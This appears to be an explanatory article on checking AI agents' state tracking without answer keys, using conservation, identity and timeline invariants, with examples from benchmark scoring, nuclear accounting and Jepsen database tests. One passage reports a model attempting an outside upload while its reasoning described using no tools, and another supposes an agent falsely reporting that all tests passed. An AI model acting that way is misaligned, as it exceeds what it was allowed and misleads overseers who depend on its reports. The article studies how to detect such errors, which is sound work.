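# Conservation, identity and timeline checks as tests of an AI agent's state tracking

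## What is a check that needs no answer key?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a payment service or a database, reading the results and choosing its next action. On a long task, the agent has to keep track of facts such as how much money is left, where the stock is, who ordered what and which events have already happened. A tracking error is a difference between the agent's account of the situation and the actual situation.

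Testers usually find such errors by comparing the agent's figures with ground-truth labels, which are figures already known to be right. But nobody has produced these labels for most of the work that people give to agents. Conservation, identity and timeline checks are meant to work without them. They use invariants, which are statements that hold in every correct state or history of a system. For example, money does not appear from nowhere, a can of soda is not in two places at once, and a parcel does not arrive before it leaves. If an agent's record breaks such a rule, a tester can tell that the record is wrong without knowing what the right one would have been.

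### The oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty decades before there were agents. Every test needs a procedure, called a test oracle, for deciding whether a system's output is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In a later text, reproduced on the software-testing blog DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, such as a table, a set of hand-calculated values, the result of a simulation or an informal statement of requirements.

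Testers often have no way to decide whether a program's output is correct, which is known as the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker called some programs non-testable because people write them to find an answer that nobody has yet, so there is nothing to compare the output with. But she also noticed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine function, whose values all lie between −1 and 1. If a program returns 4.2 for cos(72), a tester can tell it is faulty without working out cos(72). An invariant check on an agent applies the same reasoning to records of money, objects and time.

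Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, consider the oracle problem especially acute for agents built on language models. One request may have many acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable can depend on who is asking. Errors can also be harder to notice. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can make a bad decision early and show no sign of it until many steps later. Runs of more than forty steps are common when agents repair software.

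Benchmark builders get around this problem by writing an answer key. In τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves a simulated customer, each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls. The agent passes if the final database matches the one those calls would have produced and its messages contain the required strings. This settles most cases, but somebody must solve every task in advance, and the scoring can go wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes one such failure. τ-bench's scoring function works out the expected result by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, and it never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own runner, because the function captures the agent's database before the reset. But Chen's test software scored each episode separately after the session had ended, when the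 database already held the reference solution.

Of 4,320 episodes, 4,194 appeared to end with the right database. When Chen reran the recorded tool calls against a clean database, 2,883 ended with the right one. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first.

That is the situation in a benchmark, where an answer key at least exists. A shop owner who has an agent do the March bookkeeping has no reference solution to check it against, and would have little need for the agent if there were one.

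### The world, the log and the belief

"State" can mean the actual situation, what a log implies, or the situation according to the agent. The checks compare these, so the three meanings have to be kept distinct.

The world state is how things really stand, such as which cans are on the shelf or how much money is in the bank. The event log is the record of actions taken and tool results received. Martin Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005), an essay on software design, illustrates the difference between a log and a current state with a program that tracks ships. The program receives messages that the King Roy has left San Francisco, the Prince Trevor has reached Los Angeles, and the King Roy has reached Hong Kong. A simple program updates each ship's position and discards the messages. An event-sourced program also keeps the messages in order, so it can discard the positions and recompute them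 by applying every message to the starting state. This recomputation is called a replay, and stopping it early gives the positions at any earlier moment. Accounts work the same way, since an account's balance is the sum of its entries.

Replay is reliable in Fowler's design because every change to the program's state goes through a logged event. Changes in the world outside the program can go unlogged, as when a thief takes a can from the storeroom.

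For an agent, the log is usually part of what Huo and colleagues call the trajectory, a step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, their results and its replies. The calls and results are the useful part for state tracking, because the reasoning is only the agent's own account. But even calls and results can mislead. Chen cites a public audit of τ-bench airline runs in which 1,523 of 2,334 records ended with actions from the reference solution, a side effect of the scoring code. In 58 records, the whole reference sequence appeared although the agent had called no tools, so anyone replaying those logs would credit the agent with work it never did.

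The believed state is how things stand according to the agent. Decision theorists have an exact version of this idea, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, take as their starting point:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here h_t is the history of actions and observations up to step t, and b_t(s) is the probability, given that history, that the world is now in state s. A language model does not output a distribution of this kind, so Luo and colleagues have the agent write its belief as a list of entities, their states and the relations between them. A separate component checks each update for two kinds of inconsistency. An internal inconsistency is a conflict within the list, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed. An external inconsistency is a conflict between the list and what the agent has observed.

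Most agents keep no such list, and a belief that an agent never expresses is hard to determine. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that has to run a suite of software tests and report whether all of them passed. The log records a failure, but the agent reports that everything passed. The log proves the report false, but it doesn't show whether the agent misjudged the outcome or judged it correctly and reported something else. Xiao and colleagues accept the model's original reasoning text as evidence of which happened. Where that text is missing or insufficient, they call the case inconclusive unless other evidence can decide it. Reasoning text can also differ from what the model does. They cite a report by the AI company Cohere in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted an upload to an outside destination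 while its reasoning described answering without any tools.

So the believed state has to be something a tester can observe: what the agent says, what it writes in its notes and what it assumes when it acts. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports about agent software, recommends oracles that would compare an agent's claimed state with the recorded trajectory instead of relying on its final answer. A mismatch doesn't identify the cause. The software around the model may have dropped a tool result before the model wrote its report, in which case the agent may have faithfully reported a mistaken judgment.

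### The three kinds of check

A conservation check tests that a quantity is unchanged, or has changed only by recorded inflows and outflows. A cashier does one at the end of a shift. The cash in the drawer at opening, plus takings, minus refunds, should equal the cash in the drawer now. Inspectors of nuclear material use the same sum, which the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, writes as

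MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The terms in brackets give the stock according to the books. MUF, "material unaccounted for", is the difference between that figure and PE. The general term for such a difference is the residual.

An identity check tests that no object or person has been duplicated, lost or swapped. If a library owns one copy of a novel, its catalogue is wrong if it shows that copy on loan to two readers at once. Counting can't replace an identity check because a swap leaves the total unchanged, as when a cloakroom attendant mixes up two coats.

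A timeline check tests whether the stated events fit into some possible order with possible durations. Suppose a tracking page shows that a courier delivered a parcel in Leeds at nine in the morning and collected it from the sender in Bristol at ten. That order is impossible. If the page instead showed collection in Bristol at nine and delivery in Leeds at twenty past, the order would be possible but the duration would not, since the cities are some two hundred miles apart. The check can find both errors without knowing when the parcel really arrived.

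### Why passing proves little

If the invariant is true, every correct record satisfies it, so a record that fails the check is incorrect. A record that passes may still be incorrect, because satisfying the invariant is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, call an oracle complete if everything correct passes it (C implies P), sound if everything that passes it is correct (P implies C), and perfect if it is both. Barr and colleagues define the terms in the same way, by comparison with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. They add that nobody can have that oracle except in the most trivial cases. They class invariants as partial test oracles.

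Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Staats and colleagues point out, in discussing an earlier theory of testing, that an oracle that passes everything meets the requirement that correct programs pass. An invariant's value depends on how many wrong records it rules out, and some errors never violate it. Soundness is much harder to achieve. Staats and colleagues consider it rare in practice, because an oracle typically checks only some of a program's outputs and stored data and misses faults in the rest.

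The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the resulting mistake a miss, in which the tester believes the program has passed although it did something wrong. The opposite mistake is a false alarm. A true rule can cause one if the programmer writes it too strictly. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that accepts only exactly 1⅓ and so rejects 1.3334, even though the application doesn't need that much precision.

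### What "label-free" leaves in

Testers call these checks label-free because nobody supplies the right answer for the case at hand. Other information still has to go in.

A tester needs a rule that is true of the things being tracked. DevelopSense uses George Carlin's joke that cutting a crumb in two gives you two crumbs, not two half-crumbs, so the number of crumbs is not conserved the way the number of cans is. The rule also has to cover every way the quantity can change. If a shop throws out expired cans, a check based on "opening stock plus purchases minus sales" will raise an alarm whenever it does so. The expected residual also depends on how precisely the material can be measured. According to the Department of Energy, the residual should be zero for material that comes in countable items, and any other value indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake. Some residual is normal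 for bulk material because it can't be measured exactly, so inspectors also calculate the measurement uncertainty.

The tester also needs at least two records that could differ. "There are 52 cans" can break a conservation rule only when compared with something else, such as an opening count and a list of purchases and sales. If the agent calculated the 52 from those same records, the check tests only its arithmetic, because a correct calculation will balance however many cans are on the shelves.

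This makes the origin of the records at least as important as the rule. Comparing an agent's notes with one another costs almost nothing, and catches only those errors that the agent failed to make consistently. Comparing the notes with the event log brings in evidence from the tools. The strongest comparison uses an independent record, one that the agent did not write and cannot alter, such as a bank statement or a count by hand. Nuclear accounting is built on a comparison of that kind, with a stock figure from the books on one side and a physical inventory on the other. (Metamorphic testing, a relative of these methods, gets its second record by running the program again on a related input.)

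### A shop with forty cans

For example, an agent runs a shop that sells canned drinks. The shop starts with $200 in cash and 40 cans, 30 in the storeroom and 10 in a vending machine. The agent buys 24 cans for $24 and puts them in the storeroom, moves 15 cans from the storeroom to the machine, and sells 12 cans from the machine at $2 each.

| Event | Cash | Storeroom | Machine | All cans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
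| Opening | $200 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Buys 24 cans for $24 | $176 | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Moves 15 cans to the machine | $176 | 39 | 25 | 64 |
| Sells 12 cans at $2 | $200 | 39 | 13 | 52 |

The bottom row is the ground-truth label, but a tester can write several rules without seeing it. For conservation, closing cash must equal 200 − 24 + 24 dollars, and the two closing stocks must add up to 40 + 24 − 12, or 52 cans. Moving cans between the storeroom and the machine changes neither total. For identity, the 15 cans that enter the machine must be the same 15 that left the storeroom, and no can may be in both places. For the timeline, the agent cannot have sold all 12 cans before restocking the machine, because it held only 10 at opening.

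Suppose the agent's closing note lists 39 cans in the storeroom and 25 in the machine. Those figures add up to 64, but according to the log of purchases and sales there should be only 52, so the tester can reject the note immediately. A note listing 40 and 12 would pass the same check even if both figures were wrong.

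## Which tracking errors can an invariant reveal, and which pass unseen?

If a note lists 40 cans in the storeroom and 12 in the machine when the true counts are 39 and 13, it still passes a check on total cans, because the two errors cancel in the sum. A tester can use algebra to work out in advance which errors a check will miss.

### The condition for an error to escape

Write the state as a list of numbers, s. For the shop, s = (cash, storeroom cans, machine cans). A conservation check multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and w·s stands for this weighted sum. With the weights w = (0, 1, 1) the sum is the total number of cans, and with w = (1, 0, 0) it is the cash. The check tests whether

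w·s(closing) = w·s(opening) + F

F is the net inflow recorded in the log, which is everything that came in minus everything that went out. The shop bought 24 cans and sold 12, so F is 12 and the closing total should be 40 + 12 = 52.

Suppose the agent's closing figures are wrong by e, so that its believed state is s + e. If the opening figures and the log are right, the true state satisfies the equation and the residual is w·e. The error therefore escapes exactly when

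w·e = 0

In the note with 40 and 12, e is (0, 1, −1), and the 1 and −1 cancel. Errors of any size pass if they cancel, so a note listing all 52 cans in the storeroom and none in the machine would pass too.

An error goes undetected only if every check misses it. If the tester checks both cash and total cans, the undetected errors all have the form (0, k, −k), where the agent has recorded k cans in the wrong place. Adding a check on the storeroom alone, with weights (0, 1, 0), catches those too, so no error in the closing figures goes undetected. Each further check reduces the dimension of the set of undetected errors by one, unless its weights are a linear combination of weights already in use. A check on the machine would add nothing here, because the machine's figure is the total minus the storeroom's.

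The check on total cans works without any record of moves. For the storeroom check, however, the tester needs a trustworthy record of the 15 cans that left, because they are an outflow.

Agents' errors are more likely than arbitrary ones to satisfy w·e = 0, and so go undetected. Software that handles a transfer typically subtracts an amount from one place and adds the same amount to another, so the total stays correct even if the amount is wrong. Similarly, an agent that books a fuel bill under postage gets both categories wrong but total spending right.

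### Three mistakes in the shop

The table shows what three different mistakes do to the shop's closing figures.

| Mistake | Cash | Storeroom | Machine | All cans | Expected from log | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | 39 | 13 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| The purchase never reaches the stock record | $200 | 15 | 13 | 28 | 52 | −24 |
| The agent records the move as 5 cans on both sides | $200 | 49 | 3 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
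| The agent omits the sale from cash, stock and its own log | $176 | 39 | 25 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

The residual here is the agent's total minus the expected total, so a negative number means missing cans. (The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, subtracts the other way round, so in its accounts a positive difference implies a loss.)

The missing purchase leaves a residual of −24. Its size is a useful clue, so a bookkeeper who is 24 cans short will look for an entry of 24. But the size isn't conclusive, because an agent that recorded the sale of 12 cans as 36 would also end up 24 short.

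Recording a move of 5 cans instead of 15 doesn't change the total. A storeroom check can find the error if the log includes the tool's report that 15 cans moved, because the storeroom should then hold 30 + 24 − 15 = 39 cans, while the agent's figure is 49. But if the tester takes the figure of 5 from the agent's notes, the storeroom balances as well. A rule that stock can never fall below zero would catch a larger error of this kind. If the agent had recorded a move of only one can, its records would show the machine holding 11 cans and then selling 12.

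The omitted sale is the hardest to find. The closing note of 39 and 25 failed in the previous section, when the log included the sale. Without the sale in the log, the expected total rises to 64 and the note passes. If the recorded inflow is wrong by f, the residual becomes w·e − f, and here both terms are 12, so they cancel. Only an independent record can expose the mistake, such as a hand count of 13 cans in the machine or a card processor's statement showing $24 of sales.

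Different weights can at least make the check less dependent on the log. Suppose the tester values every can at its selling price, so that w = (1, 2, 2). A sale turns a $2 can into $2 of cash and leaves the sum unchanged, so the tester needs no record of sales. The opening sum is 200 + 80 = 280. Buying 24 cans at $1 each adds 48 in stock and subtracts 24 in cash, so the closing sum should be 304. If the agent leaves the sale out of its stock record and its log but takes its cash figure from the bank, its sum is 200 + 128 = 328, which is 24 too high, so the check fails. If the sale is missing from the cash figure too, the sum is 176 + 128 = 304 and the check passes.

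### Which figure is wrong?

A residual shows that something is wrong but not what. Chemical engineers face this problem because the flows they measure in a plant's pipes should obey balance equations but never quite do. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, describe how to look for a faulty meter. They adjust all the readings as little as possible to make the equations balance, allowing larger adjustments for less precise meters. Then they look for any reading that needed an implausibly large adjustment given its meter's precision.

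One of their examples is a unit with two pipes going in and two coming out. If the only equation is that total inflow equals total outflow, all four meters get the same score, 0.625, so the method can't single one out. The same problem arises in the shop, where the storeroom and the machine have equal weights in the total, so a residual of −24 could come from either.

More equations help identify faulty meters. In the example, the engineers also know the proportions of three chemicals in each stream, so they can write a balance for each chemical. The meters' scores are then 1.08, 2.73, 2.62 and 0.13. The second and third exceed the cut-off of 2.49, so those two meters are suspected. Yet when Tamhane and Mah test the three balances separately, none fails, which they explain by noting that the errors in the two meters roughly cancel within each balance. Each residual is small enough to be unremarkable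 alone, but the three together are improbable.

That gain comes from the noise in the readings, because an unusual combination of small residuals can be informative. With exact counts, such as counts of cans, each balance either holds or doesn't, so an error that passes every balance check separately also passes a joint check.

### Swapped objects and swapped digits

An identity check can also be written as an equation. An object gets a 1 for each place where the record lists it and a 0 for every other place. Each object is in exactly one place, so its numbers must add up to 1. The sum is 0 if the record has lost the object and 2 if it lists the object in two places.

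Suppose an agent keeps track of parcels in lockers and mixes up which locker holds Ana's parcel and which holds Ben's. Its record still puts each parcel in exactly one locker and one parcel in each locker, so checking those two rules doesn't reveal the error. With ten parcels in ten lockers, 3,628,800 arrangements satisfy both rules, and only one of them is correct.

To catch a swap, the tester needs a way to tell the objects apart, such as a scan of the label at the locker or a rule that a parcel stays where it was until a logged event moves it. The rule catches an agent that confuses the parcels halfway through a task, but not one that confused them when it first recorded them. Swapping cans of the same drink usually isn't an error.

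Casting out nines, a check on arithmetic that is more than a thousand years old, has a similar blind spot. It replaces each number with the sum of its digits and repeats this until one digit is left. In 347 + 586 = 933, for example, 347 reduces to 14 and then 5, and 586 reduces to 19, then 10, then 1. Since 5 + 1 = 6, the answer should also reduce to 6. It does, because 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 and 1 + 5 = 6.

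The method works because 10, 100 and every higher power of ten leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The order of the digits doesn't affect that sum, so the method misses every swap of two digits. For example, 933 and 393 both leave a remainder of 6. It also misses any other mistake that changes the answer by a multiple of nine, which on average is about one wrong answer in nine.

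A conservation check catches swapped digits if only one of the records contains them. If the agent enters the purchase of 24 cans in the stock record as 42, the total comes to 70 and the residual is 18. Swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of nine, which is why casting out nines misses the error. For the same reason, bookkeepers know that a discrepancy divisible by nine often means swapped digits.

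People who design identification numbers catch swapped digits by giving each position its own weight. The older ten-digit ISBN, for example, ends in a digit chosen to make the weighted sum divisible by 11, so swapping two different digits breaks the divisibility. Designers can choose the weights because they add the last digit themselves, but someone testing an agent can use only sums that the world conserves. If the tester weighted storeroom cans differently from machine cans, every legitimate move between the two places would change the sum, and the check would again need a record of moves.

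### Impossible timelines

A timeline check treats the time of each event as an unknown, and each known fact as a limit on the difference between two times. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, give the standard treatment. Suppose the agent placed an order on day 1 or later, delivery takes at least 3 days, and the agent believes that the goods arrived by day 3. With "start" standing for day 0, the three statements become

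start − order ≤ −1

order − arrival ≤ −3

arrival − start ≤ 3

Adding the three lines gives 0 on the left, because each time variable appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and −1 on the right. The statements together imply that 0 ≤ −1, so they can't all be true. If the agent had believed that the goods arrived by day 4, the right-hand side would have been 0 and the timeline would have been possible, with the order on day 1 and the arrival on day 4.

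Long lists of events are easier to handle as a graph. Each event is a point, and each limit of the form "B − A ≤ c" is an arrow of length c from A to B. The three statements above form a loop with a total length of −1. Any loop with a negative total length, called a negative cycle, is a contradiction because adding up its limits gives 0 on the left of the ≤ sign and a negative number on the right.

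Conversely, if the graph has no negative cycle, some timeline satisfies every limit. One such timeline gives each event a time equal to the length of the shortest route to it from the starting point. The shortest route to B can't be longer than the shortest route to A plus the arrow from A to B, which is what the limit requires. (With a negative cycle there would be no shortest route, since each further trip round the loop would make the route shorter.) So this check always detects limits that contradict one another.

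A computer can do this quickly with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which Demaine and Leiserson (2005) use in *Shortest Paths II*, a lecture for an algorithms course. The algorithm can start with every time at zero, then go through the limits one by one and lower a time whenever a limit requires it. If there are n events and some time still needs lowering after n full passes, the graph has a negative cycle. The number of steps grows with the number of events multiplied by the number of limits, so a log with a thousand events and five thousand limits takes about five million small steps.

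The check can also find contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are combined. In an example by Dechter and colleagues, John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20 and drives for 30 to 40 minutes. Fred spends 40 to 50 minutes in a carpool and arrives between 8:00 and 8:10. John arrives 10 to 20 minutes after Fred leaves home. These statements imply that Fred left between 7:20 and 7:30. A departure at 7:15 would fit Fred's own journey but not John's, because John can't have arrived before 7:40, more than 20 minutes later.

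In the same example, the check misses any error that stays within the ten-minute window. If Fred left at 7:29 and an agent believes he left at 7:22, the belief passes. Vague limits leave wide windows, and within them an agent can even get two events in the wrong order without causing a contradiction.

A negative cycle also doesn't show which statement is false. In the delivery example, the goods may have arrived later than the agent believes, the order may have gone out earlier, or the courier may have been unusually fast. In the last case, the agent's belief is correct and the check has raised a false alarm.

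Some rules offer alternatives, which makes them harder to check. If a shop has one van, either delivery A comes before delivery B or B comes before A. The tester has to try each option separately, and ten such choices can produce 1,024 combinations. Dechter and colleagues propose ways to cut down the search, but the general problem remains much harder than the version where each time difference has a single allowed range.

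### Replay

Replay is the strongest of these checks because it recomputes the whole state, which gives the tester a separate check on each of the agent's figures. If the opening state and the log are right, replay catches every error in those figures. It finds the missing purchase because it gives 39 cans in the storeroom where the agent has 15. It finds the wrong move if the log has the correct number, and it finds swapped parcels if the log records which parcel each event moved.

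A replay needs a rule for the effect of every event, and that rule can be wrong. Suppose a supplier's order form lists "24", meaning 24 six-packs. If the agent and the tester both read it as 24 cans, the replay will match the agent's count, and both will be 120 cans short of the real stock.

Replay also reproduces every error in the log. With the sale missing from the log, replay gives $176, 39 cans and 25 cans, the same as the agent. A match with the replay shows that the agent's figures follow from the log, not that they are true.

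The log therefore needs its own checks. One is to apply the invariants to the replayed state. If the log has the machine selling 12 cans from a stock of 10 before anyone restocked it, the replay gives −2 cans, and the log must be wrong. Gaps in a series of receipt numbers can also reveal missing entries, provided the agent doesn't issue the numbers. Chen cites τ-bench logs that contain actions the agent never took, and proposes requiring that, at the end of a session, the environment still holds the state the agent left and nobody has added actions after the one that ended the session.

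### Tolerances and errors that cancel later

Accounts of measured material, unlike counts of whole cans, show some residual even in normal operation. Detecting a real loss therefore takes further analysis, according to *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a Sandia National Laboratories guide to nuclear material accounting. Imprecise meters can cause a residual, and the NRC also lists recording errors and material that stays behind in the equipment as causes.

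The tester has to decide how large a residual to ignore. The Department of Energy's method combines the uncertainties of the opening stock, increases, decreases and closing stock. Suppose the shop also sells loose coffee and weighs all four amounts, each with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.1 kg. If the errors are independent, the residual has a typical error of √(4 × 0.1²), or 0.2 kg.

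An alarm set at 0.4 kg will then go off by chance about 5% of the time and will detect a real discrepancy of 0.4 kg only about half the time. Raising the threshold to 0.6 kg cuts false alarms to about 0.3%, but the check then detects the same discrepancy only about one time in six. With a tolerance, the check misses errors that nearly cancel as well as those that cancel exactly.

Small losses can also add up unnoticed if each is within the tolerance. If the shop ignores discrepancies of up to two cans a day and starts each day from a fresh count, a thief can take one can a day without triggering an alarm. Adding up the daily discrepancies reveals the loss, because after a month the total is 30 cans short.

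A check can also miss errors that cancel out before it runs. Suppose the agent forgets a delivery of 24 cans on Monday, then records another delivery of 24 as 48 on Wednesday. A check on Friday will balance, but by then the agent may have turned away customers or ordered more stock because it thought it was running out. A check after every event would have shown a residual of −24 on Monday.

Checking more often causes false alarms, though. An invoice may arrive a day before the goods, or a card payment may take two days to reach the bank, so the records disagree for a while even though nobody has made a mistake. A tester can avoid these alarms by treating goods and money in transit as separate locations, but only by knowing about them in advance. When a balance fails and no meter looks faulty, Tamhane and Mah likewise suspect a leak or deposit that the equation leaves out, or an error in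 the equation itself.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a check with a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms if most runs are correct. Suppose an agent makes a tracking error in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a check catches 60% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct runs. The check produces 30 real alarms and, on average, 9.5 false ones from the 950 correct runs, so about 76% of its alarms are real.

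In general, if p is the share of runs with an error, d the share of errors that the check catches and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The check misses 20 of the 50 errors. About 960 runs pass, so roughly 2% of passing runs are still wrong, compared with 5% of all runs before the check.

The same check's alarms become less trustworthy as the agent's errors become rarer. If only 5 runs in 1,000 contain an error, the check gives 3 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so only 23% of the alarms are real. Reducing false alarms then helps more than catching more errors. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would bring the share of alarms that are real back up to about 75%, whereas catching all five errors at the old false-alarm rate would raise it only to about a third.

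Adding checks can produce more false alarms. If a tester runs twenty independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 18% of correct runs will fail at least one. In the original example, that would be about 173 false alarms. Even if the twenty checks together caught all 50 errors, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Tamhane and Mah avoid this by fixing the false-alarm rate for the whole set of tests, at 5% in their examples, and lowering the rate for each test to match. Exact checks on countable things don't have this problem if the rules and records are right, because a correct run never fails them.

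The detection rate is harder to know. Testers can estimate it through mutation analysis, in which they plant errors and count how many the check finds. Chen did this for a set of checks on benchmark scoring code, planting seven kinds of defect, including a scorer that passes every run. Chen's invariants require, among other things, that scoring leaves the final state unchanged, that two calls give the same verdict, and that the order of scoring makes no difference. A scorer that passes every run can satisfy all of these, so catching it takes another kind of test.

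Few researchers measure detection in this way. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of test oracles that use language models, found mutation analysis in only 13 of 83 studies. The detection rate also depends on which errors the tester plants. The check on total cans would find every missing purchase but no misplaced cans, so its reported rate could be 100% or 0%. The 60% in the example would apply to a real agent only if the planted errors resembled those the agent makes.

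## How well do invariant checks find faults in ordinary software?

Database testers already use conservation, identity and timeline checks. These checks have found serious faults in commercial databases that hold records of money and orders. Much of this work comes from Jepsen, a testing project run by the engineer Kyle Kingsbury. Jepsen's software runs a real database on several machines and has many simulated clients use it at once. During the test, it often crashes machines or cuts network links. It then checks whether the recorded operations satisfy certain invariants.

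Nobody can write down the expected result of such a test in advance, because the clients' operations overlap and the database may process them in any of a huge number of valid orders, each with its own final contents.

### The bank test

Jepsen tested MariaDB Galera Cluster, which keeps copies of a database on several machines, by creating two accounts with $10 each and having clients move random amounts between them. Each transfer was a single transaction (a group of operations that should take effect together or not at all) that read both balances, calculated the new ones and wrote them back. Other clients kept reading both balances during the transfers, and every read should have shown a total of $20.

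That rule needs a proof, because some databases allow transactions to interfere with each other. Galera's documentation promised snapshot isolation, under which each transaction works from a fixed copy of the data as it stood at one moment. If two overlapping transactions change the same record, only the first to finish succeeds and the other aborts. Two overlapping transfers in this test always change the same records, so one of them must abort, and the transfers that succeed behave as if they had run one after another. Each transfer preserves the total, and each read returns the balances as they stood between two transfers, so any total other than $20 proves that the database failed to provide snapshot isolation.

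With five clients making about one request per second, Galera passed. With 20 clients making about 150 requests per second, reads showed totals of $18, $16 and $17 within a minute. Some transfers used these bad reads to calculate new balances, which made the error permanent. One run ended with $22 in the bank and another with $15. The Galera team explained that, for speed, the database did not enforce the rule that the first transaction to finish wins.

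Jepsen's *Dgraph 1.1.1* (2020) describes a similar failure in Dgraph, a database that stores networks of linked records. The test started with $100 in one account and spread it around at random. These are three readings from one run, with a dash for an account that was empty:

| Account | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a transfer of $2 from account 4 to account 6 | $58 | $11 | $1 | $2 | $20 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
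| After it | $55 | $11 | $4 | – | $20 | $3 | $7 | $100 |
| A moment later | $55 | $11 | $4 | – | $20 | $1 | $7 | $98 |

Another $3 moved from account 0 to account 3 between the first two readings. In the third reading, account 4 has paid out its $2 but account 6 no longer has them. Dgraph was moving a block of data between groups of machines at the time, and Jepsen found that a single query during such a move could combine balances from different moments. Transfers based on such a reading wrote the old balance back, and the total stayed at $98 for the rest of the test.

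The total revealed the fault but not its cause. In the original bug report, *Read skew leading to logical data corruption with tablet moves*, Kingsbury couldn't find a transfer that explained the change and wondered whether the database had rolled back one account. In a second run, the total rose from $100 to $102. This ruled out another known Dgraph bug, which made balances disappear from readings, because a missing balance can only lower the total.

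The fault was also rare. It took about 30 minutes of testing to appear, nearly 40,000 entries into the log of one run. A Dgraph developer then ran ten ten-minute tests on a newer build, which passed them all. Kingsbury later found the fault in a build slightly newer than that one, after extensive testing that had at first found nothing. According to Dgraph's *How I solved Jepsen with OpenCensus Distributed Tracing*, an earlier round of testing had found 23 issues, and the bank test failure was the most complex of the four left unresolved.

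Some faults are much easier to trigger. In TiDB, a database for general business use, Jepsen saw the total balance double in under thirty seconds with every machine working normally. When two transactions conflicted, TiDB applied one transaction's changes again instead of reporting the conflict, even though those changes were calculated from out-of-date balances. Users could turn this feature off, but a second retry mechanism stayed on, and in one test the total rose from $100 to $136 after a crash.

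Some developers now run the bank test routinely. Yugabyte runs it daily on major releases of YugabyteDB, another database that spans several machines, according to the company's *Jepsen testing*. But as with the shop's cans, the test misses errors that cancel in the sum. If a database confirms a transfer and then loses both halves of it, the total is still $100.

### The set test

The set test can detect lost writes because every item has its own identity. Clients insert whole numbers one at a time, using each only once, and record which insertions the database confirms. At the end, a client reads everything back, and every confirmed number should be there.

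In one run, Dgraph confirmed 22,187 insertions and lost 11,544 of them. All the missing numbers lay between 11,350 and 23,715, which suggested a fault that had begun and ended at particular moments. In another run, Dgraph confirmed 19,030 different numbers and returned only one. TiDB lost 64 of 378 insertions in a thirty-second test. The clients in that test stored the whole set in one field, so a client that hadn't seen the latest addition could overwrite it.

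Jepsen also checks for duplicates. Several clients simultaneously try to create a record for the same key, such as an email address, and the database should end up with at most one.

Unlike the bank test, the set test needs a list of the items added. The clients write that list and the database can't alter it, so it serves as an independent record.

### Looking for impossible orders

A database can keep every item and every dollar and still show its clients a history that could not have happened. Jepsen found one in TiDB with three transactions on a list that began as 2, 1:

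- Transaction A read the list as 2, 1 and then added 4 to the end.
- Transaction B added 5 to the end.
- Transaction C read the list as 2, 1, 5, 4.

A's read did not include the 5, so A came before B. But the final list has the 5 before the 4, so B came before A, and no order satisfies both. If we draw each transaction as a point and each "came before" as an arrow, the contradiction is a loop, like the negative cycles in the delivery example but without durations.

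*Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020) turned this reasoning into a general checker. The main difficulty was that a database doesn't reveal the order of its changes, so Kingsbury and Alvaro designed the test data to reveal it. If one client overwrites a value with 1 and another with 2, a later reading of 2 shows only the last change, not what it replaced. A counter shows how many increases came before a reading but not which clients made them. A set of unique numbers shows which additions came before a reading but not their order. A list shows both the additions and their order if clients add unique numbers to the end, so a single reading of 2, 1, 5, 4 gives the list's whole history up to that point.

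Elle draws the arrows that these readings imply and searches for loops. The search takes time roughly proportional to the length of the history, so Elle can check hundreds of thousands of transactions in tens of seconds. Knossos, an earlier Jepsen checker that searches for a valid order directly, often ran out of time or memory after a few hundred. Kingsbury and Alvaro tried Elle on four databases, TiDB, YugaByte DB, FaunaDB and Dgraph, and found violations in all of them, most of them previously unknown. They also proved that Elle raises no false alarms about the histories it checks. (They call this soundness, but in the terms that Staats and colleagues use for test oracles it is completeness.)

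That guarantee applies only if the tester looks for the right kind of loop, because some databases permit certain loops. *How To Understand That Jepsen Report* (Jaffray, 2025) gives the example of one transaction that copies x to y while another copies y to x. If they run one after the other, x and y end up equal. Under snapshot isolation, each can read the old value before the other writes, so the two values swap. Each transaction then has to come before the other, which is a loop. Snapshot isolation allows this loop, so a tester who treated every loop as an error would raise a false alarm.

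The checker can also contain mistakes. A 2019 erratum to Jepsen's *YugaByte DB 1.1.9* reports a bug in the analysis's test for whether two readers see updates in incompatible orders.

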